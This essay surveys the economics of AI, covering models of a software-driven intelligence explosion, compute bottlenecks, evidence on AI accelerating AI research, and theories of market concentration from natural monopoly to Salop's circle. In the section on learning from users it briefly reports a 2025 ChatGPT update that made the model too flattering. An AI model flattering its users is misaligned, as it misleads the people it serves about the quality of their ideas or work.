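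So far the equation has assumed that AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli's model also covers the period when some tasks still require people, which slows the rest of the research. On its baseline assumptions, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. An explosion therefore requires AI both to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient at those it already does.

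Tadepalli measures how quickly AI is taking over tasks using data from the nonprofit METR on how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed humans. Some of this progress comes from larger training runs. If we count only the part due to better software, the return is 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

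Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurements matter. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else.

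Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion by asking how much more productive a better model makes researchers. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

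Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would be more than nine times as productive. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so the latest gain per point may be higher than this average.

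The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on algorithms improving threefold a year, but the same paper cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

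### The compute bottleneck

A common objection to a software explosion is that research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require computers. During a very short takeoff there would be no time to build many more chips, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers might still be limited by how many experiments its existing computers could run.

How serious this is depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily stand in for the other. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and compute stays fixed:

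- **Elasticity of 0.5:** Ten times as much labour raises research effort 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than twofold.
- **Elasticity of 1:** A hundred times as much labour raises research effort tenfold.
- **Elasticity of 2:** A hundred times as much labour raises research effort about thirtyfold, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for takeoff. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that λ/β exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1 and labour and compute matter equally, λ/β must exceed 2. If it is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible.

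They then estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to changing prices, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for an explosion.

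But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models have grown so much that such experiments became more expensive even as the price of compute fell. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the size of the best models.

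The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates could be badly wrong if the true proportion changed over time, though a different constant proportion wouldn't affect them.

People who doubt the bottleneck argue that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, removing the bottleneck would require AI to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones, so a single improvement of this kind wouldn't be enough.

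A bottleneck may also take effect only after a great deal of progress. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.9 still allows research effort to rise 512-fold before reaching its ceiling. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while before slowing, which might be enough to transform the world.

A shortage of compute can also slow progress by making new algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms have improved the largest models more than small ones. If an algorithm works well only in a huge training run, AI researchers could invent it and still have to wait for enough computers to use it. However, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that don't need more of it.

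Some parts of AI research are also easier to automate than others, which could cause short growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49.5%, and further progress on the same process saves almost nothing. Acceleration continues only if AI also improves the other process.

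Revenue from better AI could loosen the limits on compute by paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their fullest model, but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. If takeoff depends on building data centres, it will probably take years, and the rest of the economy will have more time to adjust.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

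According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

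OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 40% fewer people is as productive as the full team without agents, the agents add about as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gave similar estimates, saying that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a much larger, fourfold gain.

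Measures of code output tend to show larger effects. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Google engineers submitted 30% more code changes in the four weeks after the company introduced its Gemini 4 Argon model, and reversed a third fewer. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, especially if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

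A better test is whether the models are improving faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes needed human edits. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

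The index rose about 30% faster than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because a few months of data may be too little to detect a 30% acceleration, which would be important if real. The report also relied on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave self-improvement much more credit, telling the *Financial Times* that it was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also credited investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no sudden change. He didn't explain how Google uses self-improvement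 or how much it contributes.

The two accounts may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu was talking about newer models than Argon, and AI may have become more useful by then. AI could also contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to maintain its pace, and AI may now supply much of that extra effort.

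## What pushes a market toward one seller

Economists have several explanations for why a market might end up with one seller. Unlike the models of takeoff, none of them includes a growth rate, and each can explain a monopoly in a market that hardly changes. For example, water pipes improve very slowly, but Joskow's *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007) lists parts of the water industry among the industries economists generally still regard as natural monopolies.

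### Fixed costs

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. If *C* is the cost of producing a given amount, *Q* is the total that buyers want, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the amounts that separate firms would produce, Joskow's condition is

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) + …

Economists call costs that meet this condition subadditive. The simplest case is *C*(*Q*) = *F* + *cQ*, where *F* is a fixed cost that a firm pays however much it sells, and *c* is the marginal cost of each unit. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit to run, and buyers want 1 billion units. A single firm spends $2 billion, or $2 per unit. If two firms split the market equally, each spends $1 billion on training and $500 million on running its model, or $3 per unit.

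Price competition can keep the second firm out, even though this waste doesn't. Suppose the first firm charges $3 and a newcomer offers an identical product for $2.90. Buyers switch, so the first firm cuts its price to $2.80. Both have already spent the $1 billion, so each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $1. At $1, they cover their running costs, but each has lost its $1 billion fixed cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A potential entrant that foresees this outcome will stay away, which leaves the first firm free to charge well over $2. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the same problem with two ping-pong ball factories, either of which could supply the whole world.

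The entrant's problem depends on the fixed cost being sunk, meaning the entrant can't get it back by leaving. If it could resell everything it had bought, it could enter whenever the price rose above $2, make a quick profit and leave. That threat would keep a monopolist's price close to $2. An AI developer can reuse its chips or rent them out, but it can't recover the computing time it used to train a model that nobody buys.

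Fixed costs also matter less in a larger market. If buyers want 100 billion units, one firm's average cost is $1.01 and two firms' is $1.02. The market is still technically a natural monopoly, but a second firm would add only a cent to the cost of each unit. It could survive on a tiny markup if something, such as a difference between the products, kept the price from falling to $1.

A firm's costs may also rise steeply as it expands. In an example from Joskow, producing *q* units costs 1 + *q*². Two units cost 5 if one firm makes both and 4 if two firms make one each. A single firm is cheaper only up to about 1.4 units. AI developers can copy a finished model for almost nothing, but they need chips and electricity to run it. A developer that runs short of either has to pay more for it or turn customers away, which leaves room for a competitor.

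### Spending on quality

So far *F* has been a given number, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training. To see why this matters, consider the Cournot model, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price adjusts to sell it all. If buyers spend a fixed total *S*, each of *N* identical firms earns *S*/*N*² before paying its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover *F*, so

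*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

A $100 billion market where each firm has a fixed cost of $1 billion has room for ten firms. If the market grows to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for twenty.

But a larger market also makes it worth spending more on quality, because a firm can sell each improvement to more people. If the fixed cost also quadruples, to $4 billion, there is still room for only ten firms. Sutton (2007) showed more generally, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, that concentration need not fall as a market grows if rivals compete by increasing their fixed spending on things like advertising or research. He compared the theory with twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chilean shops, notes that many other theories predict more firms as a market grows.

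Training runs look like the kind of spending Sutton had in mind. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced AI systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they don't know whether it will grow faster than the cost of competing in it. In the Cournot formula, if the fixed cost triples each year while the market only doubles, the number of firms falls by 18% a year, so ten firms become about four after four years. If both triple, the number stays the same.

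Korinek and Vipra think rising costs help explain why some smaller developers gave up their independence in 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

Sutton's result sets a minimum level of concentration, but that minimum may be low enough for several firms to survive. The amount of research that firms do is also a poor guide to how concentrated their market will be. *The Biotechnology Sector*, which applies his approach to another industry that depends on research, warns against reading much into any correlation between research and concentration.

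High costs don't protect the leaders from a newcomer with enough money, either. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated language models. The spending race also depends on customers being willing to pay for better quality. If most of them don't notice the improvement from a training run that costs ten times as much, a cheaper rival can keep their business.

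### Network effects and learning from users

A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more valuable to the others. On a social network, for example, 10 people can form 45 pairs and 100 people can form 4,950. A network effect can lead everyone to join the largest network, even if it became the largest by luck.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in a 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two kinds of customer arrive in random order and choose between two products, A and B. Suppose half value A at 10 points and B at 6, and the other half the reverse. Each existing user of a product adds 0.1 points to its value.

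At first, all customers choose their favourite. But if A happens to get more than 40 users ahead, even people who naturally prefer B will choose A, because its extra users are worth more than 4 points to them. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. One of the products is certain to get this far ahead eventually, after about 1,700 customers on average, but nobody can predict which. This could take a day or a century, depending on how quickly customers arrive.

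Arthur also showed that the market can lock in the worse product, if the loser would have improved more had people adopted it.

Lock-in requires the benefit of extra users to keep growing. If that benefit never outweighed some people's preference for a rival product, those people would never switch, and both products would survive. People can also use several networks at once, or abandon one together. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube coexist with Facebook, and that Myspace collapsed rapidly after Facebook arrived.

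ChatGPT users gain little directly when other people join, as Korinek and Vipra note, but they might gain indirectly if the company uses the new conversations to improve its model. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that the company with the first product on the market can learn from its customers before any rival does. Better answers then attract more customers, who provide more data. Because of this cycle and the cost of computing power, they expect that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses) will emerge for each type of application, such as generating text or images.

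The data advantage shrinks if each extra conversation improves the model less than the last. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. The leader has 4 million conversations and an error rate of 5%, while its rival has 1 million and an error rate of 10%. If both double their data, the leader collects four times as many new conversations as the rival. Yet the error rates fall to 3.5% and 7.1%, so the gap narrows from 5 percentage points to about 3.5. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns diminish quickly enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law article, argues that competition authorities overstate the advantage large platforms get from their data.

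Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that user data now hardly matters. They say developers make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts hard problems in a virtual environment and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers most need engineers who can build good environments. Training too much on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

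Narechania and Sitaraman, however, include reinforcement learning among the methods that might give the first firm a lasting advantage. They mean models that learn from customers, while Goldstein and Salib mean models that learn from exercises a developer has built. Which kind of learning matters more probably depends on the task. A developer can test a computer program without customers, but may have to watch a lesson plan or a sales pitch in use to know whether it works. Goldstein and Salib accept that learning from real work could become important, for instance in training an AI to do an electrician's job, but they think the evidence for this is weak so far.

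Even if relying on virtual environments weakens the network effect, it also raises a developer's fixed costs, which may push the market toward concentration. The developer has to pay for the environments before it sells anything, and they cost the same however many customers it gets.

Habit can also protect a market leader whose product doesn't improve with use. Korinek and Vipra think user inertia makes it much harder for competitors to win customers. Flat monthly subscriptions add to the difficulty, because people who already pay for one chatbot have to pay a second full fee to use another regularly.

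### Small differences in quality

A firm can also dominate by being only slightly better than its rivals. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Buyers must regard lower quality as a poor substitute, as when several mediocre concerts don't make up for missing a great one, and the seller must be able to serve many more buyers at little extra cost, as a singer can by making a recording. The best singer can then reach almost the entire audience, while one who is nearly as good earns far less.

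Both conditions can hold for AI. Suppose checking a contract costs a few cents with either of two models. One misses a serious problem in 1% of contracts and the other in 2%, and each missed problem costs the customer $10,000. The better model saves an average of $100 per contract, so the other couldn't compete even if it were free. But if the two models summarise emails and a mistake costs ten cents, the same difference in accuracy is worth a tenth of a cent per email, and most customers would choose the cheaper model.

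Buyers must also agree on which product is better. Korinek and Vipra report results from a popular leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024, the scores implied that OpenAI's top-ranked model would beat Google's second-ranked one about 55% of the time. People would therefore prefer Google's answer about 45% of the time, so Google might keep many customers despite ranking second. Differences between products also work against a single seller if some customers consistently prefer one model's style or use it for tasks it does well.

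### The dispute over AI as a natural monopoly

Legal scholar Tejas Narechania raised the possibility that AI is a natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied the idea to the models behind chatbots. They argued that high training costs, low running costs, and shortages of talent and computing power push the market for the most capable models toward natural monopoly. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They also noted that a single developer would be most efficient if only production costs mattered, but that it would have a lot of market power.

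At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

This was close to Bertrand competition. The published version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), still describes both fierce competition and economies of scale that may lead to concentration. They compare AI to earlier digital platforms, many of which went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to make monopoly profits. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, warns that AI could "tip" in the same way.

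Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing first that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at around $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On these rough figures, a second training run would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by about 17%, compared with the 50% increase from a second firm in the earlier example with a billion units.

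This comparison probably understates the fixed cost. Developers also pay for researchers, experiments and failed training runs, and they have to keep spending to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing a lot of money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company has to make that investment every year to remain a leader, it is part of the fixed cost.

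### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a developer can avoid much of the cost by staying slightly behind. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They compare this to a railway boom in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a company could soon build a competing line for a fraction of the original price.

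Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and was the best language model in 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research needed to develop its methods. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that other companies can now use DeepSeek's methods without repeating its research.

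Followers would have an advantage even if training stopped getting cheaper, because large increases in computing power bring only modest improvements. Suppose a tenfold increase cuts a model's error rate by 11%. A rival that spends a tenth as much on computing power would make only about 12% more errors. That would be good enough for many customers, especially at a lower price.

Followers therefore limit how long a leader can charge high prices for any particular ability, but they do not make it cheaper to be first. The market for models six months behind the frontier could have dozens of sellers while only one firm sells the newest model. Vipra and Korinek expected something similar in 2023, so the two sides partly agree. They differ over how much of the market depends on having the newest model. Customers who use models to check contracts may pay a lot for a small improvement, while those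 who use them to summarise emails may be happy with last year's model.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about innovation defends a moderate amount of concentration instead of predicting that there will be little. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize. Firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to this point, since a leader can make large profits for a few months before followers take most of those profits.

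Faster followers could therefore reduce the number of firms at the frontier. If followers take six months to match a model that cost $1 billion to train, the leader has six months to earn most of that money back. If they take only three, it has to earn the money twice as fast. Some firms might decide to follow instead.

Both sides can cite low prices as evidence. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 in early 2025 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with o3, then its most capable public model. GPT-5, which it released that August, was better and cost $1.25. Prices would fall like this in a market that was going to stay competitive, but also in one where firms were fighting to be the only seller left. A better test will be whether prices rise after some competitors leave.

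Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different markets. Narechania and Sitaraman consider the whole supply chain, including chips and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. They think open-weight models, which anyone can download, will do little to reduce concentration because developers still need large cloud providers to run them for many users. Some licences also impose limits, such as Meta's requirement that companies with more than 700 million users get its permission before using its Llama models. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the models, and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated.

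A market could also have very few AI developers that each make little profit. In one scenario that Goldstein and Salib describe, world output reaches $672 trillion in 2045 and four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1%, so each earns $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today. A market made up of only these four equal firms would still count as highly concentrated.

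### If leaders keep their best models private

Followers catch up partly by learning from what leaders release. Vipra and Korinek noticed growing secrecy as early as 2023, when OpenAI and Google withheld the size and design of their latest models. If developers stopped releasing their best models altogether, followers could no longer study those models' answers or train their own models on them.

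Losing access to the leading models' answers might not slow followers much. Vipra and Korinek cite research that found small models trained to imitate ChatGPT did well on general questions but lacked the abilities of the leading models. Followers would still have their own research, cheaper computing power, and employees who had worked for the leaders. They would probably keep improving, but they might fall further behind.

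Outsiders might not notice how far ahead a leader is. Suppose the leader's private model is a year ahead of its best product, and the followers are six months behind that product. Customers and regulators would see a six-month lead when the real lead was eighteen months. The followers would still force the leader to keep its prices low, so the market would look as competitive as before.

Goldstein and Salib's argument applies only to models that are for sale, not to what a developer can gain by using a private model, for example to design new products or do AI research. Korinek and Vipra think using models for AI research could create an "intelligence feedback loop" that puts the leading laboratory further ahead. Unlike the economic models of fixed costs, lock-in and superstars, their argument depends on the rate of AI progress.

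A developer that keeps a model private also gives up the revenue from selling it. It could sell older models instead, but those would earn less as competitors caught up. It would then have to release something better, unless investors or a government paid for its research.

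## Distance costs and why many sellers survive

Price wars like those in the Bertrand model happen only if buyers will change sellers to save a cent. Many won't if the cheaper seller is across town, works in another language or offers something slightly different from what they want. Economists treat all of these as kinds of distance. A distance cost is what a buyer loses by using a seller that is farther away or whose product fits the buyer's needs less well. Distance costs can keep several sellers in business even when one of them could supply everyone more cheaply.

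### Hotelling's line

The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out in *Stability in Competition* (1929) that a shop usually loses only a few customers when it raises its price slightly. The rest stay because they live nearby, like the way the owner does business, or belong to the same church. He represented all these reasons with one number, the cost of carrying the goods home.

In his example, 35 buyers live at even intervals along a street 35 units long. Shop A is 4 units from one end and shop B is 1 unit from the other. The goods cost nothing to make, and carrying them costs $1 per unit of distance. Prices settle at $36 for A and $34 for B. A buyer who lives 14 units from A and 16 from B then pays $50 in total at either shop, so A gets 18 buyers and B gets 17. If A cut its price by $2, it would win one more buyer but earn $646 instead of $648. If the shops stood next door to each other,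 either could take every customer by charging slightly less, so both prices would fall to zero.

Hotelling also expected sellers to drift toward the middle of the street and imitate each other's products. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found a mistake in this argument. When two sellers get too close, each is tempted to undercut the other and take all the customers, so prices never settle. If the cost of travel instead rises with the square of the distance, prices always settle, and each seller wants to be as far from the other as possible. An AI developer whose model is much like a rival's has a similar incentive to look for customers whom the rival serves badly.

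### Salop's circle

Hotelling's model assumes two shops on a street, so it can't show how many shops a market can support. Salop's *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods* (1979) replaces the street with a circle, so that every seller has a neighbour on each side, and lets new sellers enter as long as they can make a profit.

Suppose the circle is one unit around and *L* buyers are spread evenly along it, each buying one item. The *n* sellers are also evenly spaced, 1/*n* apart. Each seller pays a fixed cost *F* plus a marginal cost *c* for each item. A buyer loses *t* for each unit of distance to the seller.

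Let one seller charge *p* while its neighbours charge *r*. A buyer at distance *x* from this seller is 1/*n* − *x* from the neighbour, and doesn't mind which one to use if

*p* + *tx* = *r* + *t*(1/*n* − *x*).

Solving for *x* gives the edge of the seller's territory on one side:

*x* = 1/(2*n*) + (*r* − *p*)/(2*t*).

The seller has customers on both sides, so it sells 2*Lx* items and its profit is

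(*p* − *c*) × *L* × [1/*n* + (*r* − *p*)/*t*] − *F*.

A higher price earns more on each sale but loses buyers at both edges. Profit is highest when these effects balance, which happens when

1/*n* + (*r* − *p*)/*t* = (*p* − *c*)/*t*.

Since all the sellers are in the same position, they charge the same price. Setting *r* equal to *p* leaves

*p* = *c* + *t*/*n*.

Each seller therefore makes *t*/*n* on each of its *L*/*n* buyers, or *tL*/*n*² altogether, before paying its fixed cost. New sellers enter until that amount only just covers *F*, so

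*n* = √(*tL*/*F*).

| Case | *t* | *L* | *F* | Sellers | Price above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4 | 100 | $4 | 10 | $0.40 |
| Four times the fixed cost | $4 | 100 | $16 | 5 | $0.80 |
| Four times the fixed cost and four times the buyers | $4 | 400 | $16 | 10 | $0.40 |
| A hundredth of the distance cost | $0.04 | 100 | $4 | About 1 | Formula fails |

The second and third rows show the same opposing effects of fixed costs and market size as the Cournot model, and Sutton's warning that fixed costs may grow along with the market applies here too. In the last row, the number of sellers drops from ten to one for a new reason, which is that buyers no longer care which seller is closest. Fixed costs haven't changed, there is no network effect, and no seller is better than the others.

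More sellers aren't always better for society. At the starting point, ten sellers spend $40 on fixed costs, and buyers lose another $10 to distance, since they live a fortieth of the circle from a seller on average. With five sellers, fixed costs and distance costs would be $20 each, which lowers the total from $50 to $40. In Salop's model, free entry always produces twice the efficient number of sellers, because a newcomer counts the customers it takes from its neighbours as a gain.

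### Where the formula breaks down

Barro (2024) notes in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model* that the formula needs at least two sellers, because a lone seller has no neighbour to lose customers to. In the last row of the table, the formula would put the price 4 cents above marginal cost. But suppose the item costs $1 to make and is worth $10 to every buyer. The farthest buyer, half a circle away, loses only 2 cents to distance, so a single seller could charge $9.98 and still sell to everyone. A second seller wouldn't enter, because competition would push the price down to 2 cents above marginal cost, and each seller would then earn only $1 to cover a fixed cost of $4. Falling distance costs therefore reduce prices until the last rival leaves, and then prices can jump.

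The formula also ignores that sellers come in whole numbers. With a distance cost of $0.30, it gives 2.7 sellers. Two would enter and make a profit of $3.50 each, while a third would lose money. This hardly matters in Barro's example of New York City, which had about 33,000 retail businesses in 2019, but it matters a lot in a market with room for only two or three AI developers.

In the simple version, each buyer purchases one item at any price. Barro lets buyers purchase less as the price rises, and finds that *c* + *t*/*n* is still nearly right when the markup is small compared with the marginal cost. But software often has a tiny marginal cost and a large markup. If the formula gives a markup of twice the marginal cost, and a 1% price rise makes each customer buy 2% less, the true price is about 40% lower than the formula predicts.

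When sellers are so far apart that the buyers between them are barely willing to buy, each seller sets its price just low enough to keep those buyers. If costs rise, some sellers leave, and the rest have to attract buyers who live farther away. Salop showed that in this case higher costs can lower prices in the long run, and a larger market can raise them.

For AI, the most important assumption is probably that all sellers are equally good. At the starting point in the table, a buyer standing at one seller's door would lose 40 cents by going to the next seller. If the next seller's product is worth 50 cents more to everyone, that seller can charge slightly more than its marginal cost and still win this buyer, and the local seller can't match the offer without making a loss. An advantage that starts at 5 cents reaches 40 cents in three years if it doubles every year, and in three months if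 it doubles every month. Distance costs therefore protect followers for less time in a fast takeoff, unless the followers improve just as quickly.

### Distance in space

Economists have studied physical distance most closely in cities, where some forces pull people together and others push them apart. The benefits of being close together are called agglomeration economies. Employers in a large city can choose from more workers, workers can change jobs without moving house, and people learn from their neighbours. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) reports that in 2020, average wages in an American metropolitan area were about 4% higher than in one half its size. Some of that difference may exist because productive people choose to live in big cities.

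If agglomeration were the only force, everyone would end up in one city. But rents, traffic, pollution, crime and disease drive people away, and they get worse as a city grows. Transport costs also keep some activity away from the centre, since farms and mines have to stay where the land is, and the people who work there need shops and services nearby.

Cheaper transport often concentrates people in one region, even though it lets them live farther apart. Paul Krugman explained why in a 1991 model in which factories have fixed costs and farmers can't move. Suppose a firm sells 60 machines a year in the east of a country and 40 in the west, and each factory costs $100 a year to keep open. If shipping a machine across the country costs $4, supplying the west from an eastern factory would cost $160 a year, so the firm opens a second factory in the west. If shipping falls to $2 a machine, supplying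 the west from the east costs $80 a year, which is less than keeping the western factory open, so the firm closes it. Its workers move east, which makes the eastern market larger and gives the next firm a stronger reason to go there.

The history of cities fits this pattern. In *Urban Networks*, Glaeser, Ponzetto and Zou (2015) observe that Europe and the eastern United States urbanised when transport was expensive, and still have many smaller cities. The western United States, Latin America and Asia urbanised mostly after 1900, when transport was cheaper, and grew huge ones. Busan, South Korea's second-largest city, would also be the second-largest in Western Europe. Transport isn't the only difference. It is also much easier to build houses in Houston than in Amsterdam.

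A better connection can also turn two centres into one. Before the Brooklyn Bridge, Manhattan and Brooklyn were separate cities with their own business districts. As Glaeser and colleagues describe, the bridge joined them into one labour market, and they later became one city.

AI resembles the firm with cheap shipping. A developer can send answers from one data centre to customers on several continents for almost nothing, so it has little need to build a separate business in each place, and a local competitor gets little protection from being nearby. Distance still matters when a task can't wait for data to travel. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give as examples automated trading and drones in combat, where a local system can react before a distant one has received the information. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make many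 of its own decisions.

Congestion is a weaker limit on AI developers than on cities. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a mathematical model of the AI market, limits each developer's computing power and finds that this limit lets developers charge more than their running costs even when they compete hard on price. But a developer can build another data centre and copy its model there, and Manhattan has no comparable way to expand, so the all-conquering city in Hanson's parody is a poor guide to how large an AI company could become.

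### Distance in product fit

Customers for AI also differ in what they need. A company that screens card payments wants an answer in a fraction of a second, while a chemist may be willing to wait an hour for a better one. A law firm in Helsinki needs good Finnish. A hospital may have to keep its records within the country, and a defence ministry may distrust any foreign developer. A start-up with little money may care mostly about price. Each of these needs puts some sellers closer to the customer than others.

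*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* represents such differences with a logit formula, which economists often use to predict how people divide themselves between products. If two models cost the same, the better one's share is

1/(1 + e^(−*g*)),

where *g* is its advantage in quality compared with how widely buyers' other preferences vary. If *g* is 0.2, the better model gets 55% of the market. If *g* is 2 it gets 88%, and if *g* is 5 it gets 99.3%. The better model never gets quite everyone, but it can come close if buyers care a lot about quality and little about anything else.

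Prices give some idea of how large these distances are. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business use of language models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a service that connects software to models from many developers. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones that did equally well on tests of intelligence. Yet they consistently handled less than 30% of the text, as the blogger whoisnnamdi emphasises in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If a task costs $1 on an open-weight model and $10 on a closed one, a customer who chooses the closed one must think the open one is at least $9 worse in some other way.

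That customer may be paying for reliability, legal assurances or technical support, which are differences in fit. But the tests may also miss differences in ability, in which case the premium reflects quality. Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence that fit matters. They report that no model leads in every kind of use and that some uses need far more intelligence than others. If models differed only in overall quality, the same one would lead in every use.

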